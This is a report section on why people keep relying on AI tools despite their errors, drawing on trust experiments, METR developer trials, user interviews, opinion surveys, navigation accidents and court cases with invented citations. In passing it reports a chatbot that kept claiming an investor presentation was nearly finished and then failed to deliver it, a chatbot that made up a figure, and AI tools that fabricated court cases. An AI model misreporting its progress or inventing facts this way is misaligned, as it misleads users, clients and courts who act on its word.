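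Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.03 after a serious mistake and 3.27 after a minor one. Timing alone mattered little, with averages of 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. Severity and timing together mattered more: trust averaged 2.72 after a serious mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor one in the same place. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

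The comparisons between particular conditions were statistically significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was also no longer statistically significant. The result still agrees with Sanchez's finding that recent errors reduced trust in a simulated farm vehicle more than earlier ones did. It is also relevant to the question the route-guidance experiments left open, because people in this study judged a tool partly by how much harm its errors could do, as well as by how often it was wrong.

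As in the experiments on algorithm aversion, people who saw a mistake at the end had no chance to regain their trust. Several participants who saw a mistake on the first image said their opinion had improved as the system got the rest right, at least in the social media setting. Freel and colleagues measured only ratings, so we can't tell from their results whether a half-point drop would make anyone stop using the system or check its next answer.

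### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments differ most in whether people could do without the AI.

| Experiments | Could people do without the AI? | Pay for success | Experience of the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive adviser | No | None | Five short conversations |
| Optional chatbot | Yes, on each problem | None, or 20 cents and a lottery ticket per right answer | Up to seven problems |
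| Diagram tool | Yes, by bidding zero | 50 cents per diagram | Ten attempts by someone else |
| Image classifier | No | None | 14 images |

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a single session, so they could not show how reliance changes over weeks or months. This matters more for use, which people can reconsider every day, than for acceptance, which is a decision about one answer. A person who accepts four wrong answers in half an hour may still drop the tool the next week, after her boss finds one of them. Or she may become more careless if the tool goes months without an obvious mistake.

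The tasks were unfamiliar too. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked how smooth the Earth would be if it were as small as a billiard ball, which few people have a routine for judging. At work, people often know what a good answer looks like and have sources to hand, so they may catch errors that these participants missed. But they are rarely warned to think critically just before they read an answer, and they usually have other things to do.

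Low stakes probably made people less careful, as the group with pay and feedback suggests. But that group still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, so low stakes don't explain everything. Twenty cents is also a very small incentive, and people may behave differently when a mistake could get them fired. Johnson's medical experiment suggests that higher stakes can also fail to help when people can't reliably tell right advice from wrong.

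The error rates in these experiments were far higher than those of current AI systems on most everyday questions, because researchers need frequent errors to get enough data from a short session. A user whose chatbot gets one in 50 answers wrong might not see an obvious error for weeks, and so has far fewer chances to notice errors than a participant whose chatbot fails on half of the problems. If people adjust slowly to a tool that is wrong half the time, they will probably adjust even more slowly when errors are rare, although they will also need to adjust less.

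### Whether the time saved is real

People may put up with an AI tool's errors because it saves them time. In all of this section's experiments, the researchers, rather than the participants, decided how much a success was worth. Software development offers a better test of this explanation because programmers use AI on their own work for hours a day and can judge for themselves whether it helps, although their judgement has turned out to be unreliable.

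The METR trial described earlier, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The true slowdown was probably between 2% and 39%, but the developers thought AI had shortened their work by roughly a fifth. Accepting AI's errors to save time would therefore have seemed sensible to them, even though AI slowed them down.

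The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones in 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the first ranges from 38% less time to 9% more, and the second from 15% less to 9% more.

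The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer in the second trial avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that this trial can't show by how much.

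Self-reported figures are much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents typically said only 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording. Someone can build a chart much faster with AI but gain little from it if she wouldn't have bothered to make it before.

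Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on two or more of the survey's measures. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to do so.

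Records of actual work suggest that AI saves time on some tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examines work that seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It estimates that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks, but treats this as an upper limit on the overall benefit because people choose to use AI where it helps most.

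A developer who uses an AI tool in 2026 despite its errors is therefore more likely to be right about the benefit than one who did so in early 2025. But the 2025 developers felt much the same about the benefit, so feeling faster is poor evidence that a tool is worth using despite its errors. Developers also can't tell from that feeling how much of the time they save on writing code goes back into finding and fixing mistakes, so someone has to measure both.

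The refusals in the second trial are the strongest sign in any of these studies that people want to keep using a tool that makes mistakes. These developers gave up paid work, at $50 an hour, to avoid doing half of their tasks without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate accounts for some of the refusals. One developer from the first trial was torn about coming back because "I really like using AI!" A developer in the second trial compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR measured how long tasks took, but not how tiring they were. If AI makes programming less tiring, a developer could have good reason to prefer it even when it saves no time, and little reason to give it up over an error she can fix.

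## What users say about errors and benefits

METR's trial couldn't show what its developers thought they would lose without AI besides time. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily chatbot users at length, and their findings suggest one answer is the feeling of capability described earlier. Researchers have surveyed far more people about use, trust and mistakes, but in much less depth.

### Fifty-one regular users

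The study ran from April to July 2025 in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Market research firms recruited the main participants, all of whom used at least one chatbot daily. Of the 51 people who took part, 40 mainly used ChatGPT. The main participants began with a video diary of three AI experiences they found noteworthy, good or bad. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and often went through their recent chatbot conversations with them. In each city, four participants gave another interview alongside a friend or relative, who might remember things differently. Twelve people also gave a follow-up interview by video.

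Participants most often described feeling better able to shape their lives as they wished. Beacock and colleagues call this perceived agency and divide it into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What people felt better able to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | Get particular tasks done | A man who didn't know what a door part was called sent ChatGPT a photo of it. |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | A participant in Germany discussed philosophy with AI to put his thoughts in order. |
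| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | A woman used AI to calm down when anger clouded her judgement. |
| Relational | Deal with other people | A salesman described using AI to profile someone's personality before an interview. |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | The parent of an autistic boy felt able to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. |

Most people reported more than one kind of benefit, though relatively few felt better able to deal with institutions. Some also credited AI with concrete results. Charmaine (all names are pseudonyms), who lives in Singapore, said that using AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings had earned her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues.

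Rhonda, an American business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors at short notice. It kept telling her that the work was nearly finished, then failed to deliver ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. Yet she said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". The failure mattered little to her compared with the benefits she believed she had gained from AI. She said it had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

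Sal, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. When he demanded to know how it would avoid doing this again, it replied with a fire emoji. He laughed this off and told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

From cases like these, Beacock and colleagues conclude that daily users weigh how much more capable they feel with a chatbot against the harm an error might do them. On this view, users are judging themselves and how the chatbot makes them feel, more than the machine. This differs from Muir's stage model, in which users would trust a chatbot for performing well and withdraw that trust after a failure.

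### Which decision the interviews explain

Rhonda's story is about use, and Beacock and colleagues don't report whether she became more cautious, for example by asking to see a draft sooner or keeping urgent work away from the chatbot. Sal, however, was explaining why the mistake had not made him more careful. If he already expected the chatbot to be wrong often, he learned little from one more error and had no reason to stop using it. But despite his low opinion of it, he discussed investments at length on the basis of an invented number.

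Teddy, the salesman in the table, said a small chance of error was worth the risk if he thought a mistake would do little harm. This is close to the earlier formula for use, with a high *r* and a low *L*. It fits poorly with the paper's claim that people don't need a chatbot to be reliable, because Teddy presumably would not have taken a large risk of a serious mistake. When ChatGPT got stuck on one task, he switched to DeepSeek, a rival chatbot. Rhonda gave up on the chatbot for her presentation. Both stopped using a particular tool for a particular task after an error, but they kept using AI.

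People can also keep using a chatbot without feeling that it makes them more capable. Isaac, a young man in Singapore's semiconductor industry, often used AI to look things up, but said he had always felt in control of his life and that AI had nothing to do with it. Saving some time is enough to explain why users like him keep using AI.

These findings are weaker evidence against the older theory of trust than the paper suggests. Lee and See already treated trust as one of several influences on reliance, and a feeling of capability could be another.

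Perceived agency may help explain why people open a chatbot, but trust still seems to affect whether they believe its answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI followed more of its wrong answers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a similar result from an image-classification task in which participants received guidance that was right only half the time. Among participants who thought the guidance came from AI, those with a more favourable view of the technology did worse. There was no such difference among participants who thought it came from humans.

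### Unstable lives and low self-confidence

Perceived gains varied, and Beacock and colleagues found that they were largest among people with unpredictable lives, who might lack money, secure housing or people to turn to. These participants used AI for more parts of their lives, including sensitive ones. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt cut off from family and friends. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her advisor and her "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used AI for administration, lesson planning and proofreading, but not for emotional subjects.

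The formula for use would predict this pattern, because a correct answer has a higher *V* for someone who has nobody else to ask. If a correct answer saved the office worker 120 minutes instead of 30, an unchecked chatbot would be worth using at a reliability above 33% rather than 67%. But a wrong answer could also harm Angela more than Nathan, because she was asking about her health, her relationship and her job, and had fewer people around her who might notice bad advice. The users who gain the most may therefore also be most at risk from errors, although the study didn't measure harm.

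Participants who doubted their own judgement tended to treat the chatbot as the expert and blame themselves for its failures. Lila, an American, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT until she was stuck in a loop, then blamed herself for wasting time. Users who respond this way learn nothing about the chatbot's reliability, so they have no reason to check it more next time. More confident users like Teddy were more willing to abandon a bad conversation.

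Lee and Moray's plant operators behaved similarly, as did the unsure students who followed an unreliable adviser. The finding on self-confidence is therefore more credible than the one on unstable lives, which has less support from other research. The researchers inferred both patterns from the interviews and did not measure stability or confidence separately.

### The people the interviews missed

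The study's main participants could not include anyone who had given up chatbots because of errors. If 1,000 people started using a chatbot and 5% of the remaining users quit over a mistake each month, about 540 would be left after a year. Interviews with only those 540 would miss the roughly 460 people who had quit. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose enthusiastic adopters and that their sample isn't representative. Their evidence shows that some people keep using a chatbot after a serious failure, but not that most people do.

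In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults, 51% of whom said they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Pew asked these non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
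| Worried about how personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

About 39% of all adults therefore avoid chatbots at least partly because they doubt their accuracy. But those doubts may be the deciding factor for far fewer. Since 83% of non-users said they weren't interested, at most 17% of them (about 9% of all adults) can have cited inaccuracy without also citing lack of interest. Inaccuracy could still deter more people than that, because some may have lost interest after hearing that chatbots make things up.

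Pew repeated these figures in an October analysis. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) notes that this analysis drew on the same February survey, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. The five reasons also don't separate people who quit after a bad experience from people who never tried a chatbot.

Both sets of findings could be right. Someone who has never used a chatbot knows only its reputation, while a daily user can weigh its errors against benefits she has experienced. Distrust might then keep people from starting to use a chatbot but lead few users to stop. To test this, researchers would have to follow people from their first use and record which errors they encounter and when they stop using it.

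The interviews also depend on people's explanations of their own behaviour, which can be as wrong as the METR developers' estimates of their own speed. Rhonda's estimate of her potential is even harder to verify. The researchers asked people to reflect on how AI had affected them over time and, in follow-up interviews, to respond to the researchers' hypotheses. Such questions can encourage people to make their experiences sound more coherent than they were.

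Some participants doubted their gains too. Travis was relieved at how much AI helped him analyse data, but he caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues accept that perceived gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills people will need later.

Participants' relaxed attitude to chatbot errors might not extend to AI agents, which few people had in mid-2025. Most participants were then using chatbots that answered questions, and a chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent can send a message or change a file before its user has seen the error, so the possible loss may be larger and harder to weigh in advance.

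Google paid for the research, and four of the nine authors worked there, including Beacock, who led the writing. Google makes a chatbot and stands to benefit if people believe that users care less about errors than about feeling capable. However, most participants mainly used a competitor's product, and the paper's warnings about lost skills and illusory gains would not help Google promote its chatbot. The funding is a better reason to have other researchers repeat the study than to dismiss it.

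### How common it is to use AI without trusting it

Surveys can show whether people like Sal are unusual. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports an August 2026 Pew survey in which 35% of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely, up from 25% a year earlier. Of these users, 57%, or about one in five US adults, said they at least sometimes saw information there that they thought was inaccurate. The 2025 figure was about one in eight adults, so more people now get news from chatbots despite noticing mistakes.

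Many of these users can't be sure of catching an error. Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised the same survey, reports that only 29% of them found it easy to tell what was true, while 36% found it difficult and 34% weren't sure. In 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*, 24% had found it easy and 33% difficult. (The August survey also covered AI search summaries, which 58% of those who had seen them trusted at least to some extent.)

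The number of errors people notice is a poor measure of how many there are. Someone may think an accurate report is false because she dislikes it, or believe a false one because it sounds plausible. Pew Research Center describes an analysis of 3,000 answers to questions about the news, in which 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. At that rate, someone who asked five questions would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer. Yet only about half of the people who got news from chatbots in 2025 said they at least sometimes came across inaccuracies. Some of the problems may not have been false statements, and AI systems have improved since the analysis, but users probably missed many errors.

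Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% of the software developers in its 2025 survey used AI tools, up from 44% in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Even if every developer who trusted AI also used it, at least 46% of all developers surveyed used it without saying they trusted it, which is more than half of the users. Some of them may have been undecided, and better tools may have changed some minds since then.

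The same method works on the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a survey in nine countries including Argentina, Japan and the United Kingdom. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, so at least two thirds of those who had used AI for information were not. Their discomfort needn't be about accuracy, though, since someone could get good answers from a chatbot and still want human journalists to do the reporting.

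People who use AI tend to trust it more than people who don't. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that in another Reuters Institute survey, the *Digital News Report 2026*, about a fifth of people across all countries trusted answers from chatbots. Among those who actively used chatbots for news, the figure was 44%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Trust could be leading people to use chatbots, or using them could be building trust. Still, more than half of the active users didn't say they trusted AI-generated news.

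*How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026), by the polling company YouGov, draws on a survey of 2,000 US adults, and Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* summarizes the main results. Of Americans who search for information online, 76% said they trusted information from a maps or navigation app, 70% from a search engine and 28% from an AI assistant. People may trust maps apps more partly because they soon find out whether directions were right, so trust in a good app can build with use. The AI figure also covers people who don't use AI assistants, so it doesn't show how many users distrust them. Americans may also be unusual, since their rate of AI-assisted search was the lowest of the 19 markets YouGov surveyed, at 48% compared with 89% in India.

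This kind of distrust predates ChatGPT. In October 2022, the month before its release, Sarah Kreps and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans about five uses of AI, including surgery and self-driving cars. *The “trust paradox” of AI* (Dolan, 2023) reports that people supported the technologies more than they trusted them, with the widest gap for police surveillance. Their reasons included believing that the benefits outweighed the risks, hoping that later versions would be more trustworthy, and fearing that they would miss out. Supporting a technology isn't the same as using it, but the first reason resembles what Beacock's participants said about chatbots.

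### Why the gap needn't mean carelessness

The surveys mostly compare trust with use, and a person who distrusts a tool can use it carefully, so these figures don't prove that people are reckless with tools they know to be faulty. Suppose three office workers all have a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. A correct answer saves each of them 30 minutes, and a check takes five minutes and catches 70% of errors, as in the earlier example.

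| What she asks about | Time lost to a wrong answer | Does she check? | Average gain per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 60 minutes | Yes | 5.8 minutes |
| Contracts | 60 minutes | No | −6.0 minutes |
| Ideas for an office party | 5 minutes | No | 16.0 minutes |

All three could truthfully say that they use the chatbot every day and don't trust it to be right, so a survey of use and trust would put them in the same category. But only the second is being careless. The first checks the chatbot's answers, and the third asks only questions where errors hardly matter.

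The wording of the question can also widen the gap. A developer asked "Do you trust the accuracy of AI-generated code?" may take it to mean "Would you use the code without testing it?" If so, "no" is the careful answer, and a fall in trust could mean developers have learned more about the tool's limits. A small gap would be no more reassuring, because people who trust a chatbot completely and never check it would show no gap but would accept all its errors.

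YouGov asked Americans who search with AI what they do after getting an answer, which helps show whether they use the answers carelessly. According to Search Engine Journal, 22% said they most often click on the links supplied, 16% compare the answer with other apps and 17% typically stop there. Among people who search with AI every day, 33% most often click on the links, but 17% stop at the answer, the same share as among AI searchers in general. Search Engine Journal nonetheless concludes that the heaviest users are the least likely to treat an answer as the end of the search.

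These replies may overstate how much people check. A person might click on a link to read more or to buy something, not to check the answer, and people can exaggerate their habits. In the browsing records described earlier, people very rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries, although those summaries are a different product from the assistants YouGov asked about.

YouGov also found that 32% of people who use AI assistants for search turn to them after trying other sources, twice as many as start with them. This habit could help people catch errors even if they never open the links in an answer, because they can compare it with what they have already read.

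### Knowing about errors and still not checking

People who know that AI makes mistakes may still fail to check its output when they should. In a study described in Scientific American, Chi B. Vu and colleagues at Boston University tested whether reminders would help. They warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

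Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities before the study. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Vu told Scientific American that the message was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI on certain tasks, rather than simply ignored.

In the formula for checking, a warning should lower a person's estimate of *r*, while a deadline raises *c* because five minutes matter more to someone who is running out of time. If both tasks had similar deadlines, time pressure alone can't explain why only one warning worked. The students' confidence in ChatGPT's mathematics probably played a part. That confidence may have been partly justified, since AI systems have become much better at mathematics and a warning about it can soon go out of date. The mathematics may also have been harder to check, because a student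 can compare a summary with its source but may have to solve a problem again to check the answer.

Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a longer lesson also failed to help with mathematics, in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned some students in their last year of high school to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce that share.

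People who know that a tool can err may still be unable to tell when a particular answer is wrong. Dagmar, a German lawyer who used AI for translation in her practice, told Beacock and colleagues that it presents wrong results so believably that she finds them hard to tell from right ones. Her obstacle is a low *d*, meaning that she may not find the error even if she checks.

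## Navigation accidents and invented court citations

Participants in experiments and interviews are rarely harmed by the errors they miss, but newspapers and courts have recorded cases where people were. Some drivers have followed their navigation devices into danger, and some lawyers have filed arguments based on court decisions that an AI system made up.

### Drivers who followed the directions

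For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) used newspaper articles to compile a list of accidents linked to navigation devices, because no official list existed. Public-health researchers use the same method for rare events that nobody counts. The team searched a news database for English-language articles from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. Removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event left 158 incidents. Two team members trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident, leaving a blank where the article lacked enough detail.

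| Type of incident | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash involving a single vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two people died in these incidents, but more than half of the incidents caused no death or serious injury. One group of skiers set off for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

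Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported by US police. Many of the drivers hit a low bridge, or a wall or guardrail on a narrow road. The difference suggests that the devices contributed, since ordinary driving errors should produce a typical mix of crashes. But newspapers may have exaggerated the difference, because a lorry stuck under a bridge is more newsworthy if a navigation device sent it there.

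Lin and colleagues could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of them, the device's map included the road but had missing or incorrect information about it. Most often this information concerned the road's physical characteristics, such as its surface or width, which played a part in 30 incidents. The paper's summary gives this share as over 24%, but it is about 19% of all 158 incidents. Another 17 incidents involved the height of a bridge or tunnel.

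Drivers usually notice different errors from these. Earlier research on everyday driving found that devices often annoyed people by misjudging the car's position or failing to cope with a deliberate detour. Neither problem appeared in any of the 158 incidents. A driver can know her device's usual faults well without having learned about the ones most likely to kill her.

Where the articles said whether the driver was local, 78% of incidents involved someone from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area and had followed the device's directions. People also use navigation more when they are away from home, so the 78% doesn't by itself show that strangers are at greater risk. The risk per trip would be the same for strangers and locals if strangers made 78% of all trips with a navigation device, and about 3.5 times as high for strangers if they made half.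 A greater risk is plausible, because strangers need the directions more and are less able to recognise bad ones. In the driving simulators described earlier, people also seemed to rely less on traffic reports in a city they knew.

Not all of these incidents were failures to check the directions, since a driver looking at the screen can hit a cyclist even when the directions are correct. Distraction by the device was associated with more serious incidents and played a part in 21 of the deadly ones. In five of those, the driver was using a nonessential feature, such as zooming in on the map.

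We also can't use the incidents to estimate how often people follow dangerous directions, because nobody counted the trips that went well. More than a billion people use navigation systems. Even if newspapers reported only one incident in a thousand, there would have been 158,000 over the whole period, or about one for every 6,300 users. Newspapers also tend to over-report deaths, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so the recorded share of fatal incidents is probably too high.

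Lin and colleagues show that people sometimes accept directions that conflict with what they can see through the windscreen. They don't report whether the drivers had caught their devices making mistakes before, so the study doesn't show that people do this after learning that a device is unreliable. Many devices already give a warning at startup to watch the road, but Lin and colleagues regard such blanket warnings as ineffective.

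### When other people bear the harm

Johannes Schöning, who worked on that study, later led a similar project in Switzerland. His team searched English-language news for road problems caused by navigation systems and found 90 cases between 2010 and 2023, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. Half of the traffic disruptions in these reports were jams. A third came from heavy vehicles passing through, especially on roads not built for so much traffic.

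Near Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail closed to vehicles. Their drivers follow the navigation device instead of the signs, as most drivers did in the simulator experiment with the illegal left turn. These drivers lose time and may damage their vehicles, so the lack of real consequences in a simulator can't explain their behavior.

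In other cases the driver has little reason to object to the directions. At Easter, navigation systems divert holiday traffic from a congested motorway into the villages around San Bernardino, where residents can no longer get through. For a driver who saves ten minutes this way, the directions are correct, and she could check them and still follow them, even though they harm the residents. The same reports therefore mix overreliance with a conflict of interest between drivers and residents, and more careful checking would reduce only the overreliance.

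### Invented cases in court

Lawyers would seem much less likely than tourists to accept a false answer, because they have a professional duty to check what they file, an opponent who wants to find their mistakes, and usually enough time to look up a case. Courts have also publicly punished people since 2023 for filing material invented by AI.

In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist when opposing a motion to dismiss an injury claim. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they had used ChatGPT for the research. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

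Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether such inventions were a real problem. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases at an early stage, more than 30 of them added in May 2025. The database held 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

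The number of new cases per quarter now seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, when Robert's article appeared. Some of this fall may only reflect the time it takes to find court decisions. Earlier in the year, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, but his total for the first quarter is now well above that. The totals for later quarters may grow in the same way.

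Charlotin attributes the decline in invented citations reaching the courts mainly to better AI tools. If he is right, the tools are inventing fewer citations, and the decline is not evidence that people have started checking more.

Most people who file invented citations may not be lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of the entries in a British collection as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Only 18% involved lawyers acting for others, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Someone without legal training may not know how to look up a case, so the total in Charlotin's database greatly overstates the number of careless professionals.

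The database also misses errors that neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge caught, because it covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and usually found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. ABA Journal reports that judges have begun to criticise lawyers for failing to notice their opponents' fake citations, and that at least two refused to award fees or other relief for this reason.

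Even a complete count of errors wouldn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI's help. Suppose courts catch 1,500 filings with invented material in a year. That would be about one in 670 if people filed a million documents with AI's help, and one in 6,700 if they filed ten million. Nor does anyone know how many of these documents contained errors that the writer found and removed. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

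### Caught a second time

Most entries of this kind concern a first known offence, and the offender may not have realised that AI invents cases. People who do it again after being caught are better evidence about whether users keep relying on AI after an error is discovered.

Raja Rajan, a lawyer for nearly 40 years, cited invented cases while defending a company in federal court in Pennsylvania. LawNext's *My dear Miss Glory, the robots are not people, says judge* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the judge fined him $2,500 and ordered him to take a one-hour course on AI and legal ethics. The judge had a standing order requiring anyone who used generative AI to find legal authorities to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate.

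About a year later, the same judge caught Rajan again in the same case. Rajan had filed a motion with several erroneous citations, including at least one to a made-up case. The judge, Scott, explained in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc* (2026) that Rajan had submitted an AI-generated document without verifying it. Rajan said that he had rushed because he thought his time to object was running out, that the other side had refused to discuss the matter with him, and that he didn't normally do this kind of work. He asked for a penalty of $950, noting that he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Scott fined him $5,000 and ordered more training.

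W. Perry Hall repeated the error even faster. He represented two grandchildren in a dispute over family trusts before the Alabama Supreme Court, and his opening brief (a written legal argument) cited several cases that did not exist. His opponent pointed this out in a brief. In a footnote to his reply, Hall admitted only to misquoting two articles, blamed his first use of an AI research tool, and promised, "The mistake will not recur." McCool found in the court's main opinion, *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026), that the second and third citations after that promise were to cases that did not exist.

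In the brief Hall was answering, the opponent had already told the court that he could find no record of one of those two cases. Hall didn't need to search a legal database to discover the problem, but he cited the case at least four times in his reply.

The court dismissed the appeal, so Hall's clients lost their chance to have it heard. It ordered him to pay $17,200 to the other side, plus double the costs of the appeal. It also barred him from filing there again unless another lawyer signed too, and referred him to the state bar. Another justice wrote that it was hard to imagine how this could have happened unless Hall had used AI to write the apology.

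Similar cases have come up elsewhere:

- In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing lawyers reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer responsible kept using the same flawed research methods and still did not check the results.
- Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them, as Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes.
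- The large law firm Gordon Rees told a judge that it had adopted a cite-checking policy after filing fabricated citations. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 firm accused of filing brief riddled with AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that an opponent in another case then accused it of doing so again. This is only an accusation, and different lawyers at the firm may have been responsible.
- Reason (2026) quotes a federal judge who had fined two defence lawyers $3,000 each and then found another faulty citation in their work. The judge wrote that the earlier sanctions seemed to have had "little, if any, remedial impact". This time they had cited a case wrongly and claimed that it was binding, a mistake that lawyers can also make without AI.

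These cases show that a fine, a public reprimand or a warning from an opponent sometimes fails to make a professional check an AI tool's output, but they can't show how often. Suppose judges fined 1,000 lawyers and 20 of them filed invented citations again. Those 20 would attract a lot of attention, while the other 980 would go unnoticed, whether they had started checking, stopped using AI or avoided getting caught. Judges and opponents also presumably read a known offender's citations more carefully, so a second offence is more likely to be discovered than a first.

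### Why the lawyers didn't check

Some first offenders say they didn't know about the risk. 404 Media's *18 lawyers caught using AI explain why they did it* describes a California lawyer who used four chatbots for his briefs and was fined $10,000. He told the court he hadn't known that generative AI often makes up legal sources. Many first offenders, and people without lawyers, may well not have known, but ignorance can't explain a second offence. People outside the legal profession have also missed errors they had every reason to expect. The writer of *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on public debate, acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had fabricated or misattributed, according to Scientific American.

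Time pressure is a more plausible explanation for a repeat offence, and some of the Boston University students who failed to check ChatGPT's mathematics also gave this reason. Scott rejected it in Rajan's case because she would readily have granted him an extension if he had asked. He may still have felt hurried. But lawyers explaining themselves to a judge have an obvious reason to blame haste rather than indifference, so their explanations are weaker evidence than their filings.

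Sometimes the person who signs a document assumes that somebody else has checked it. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb mainly for failing to supervise another lawyer at his firm who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently rare. Delegation to juniors probably isn't the main cause of such filings, because many of the lawyers involved have few juniors or none. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 US cases and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms.

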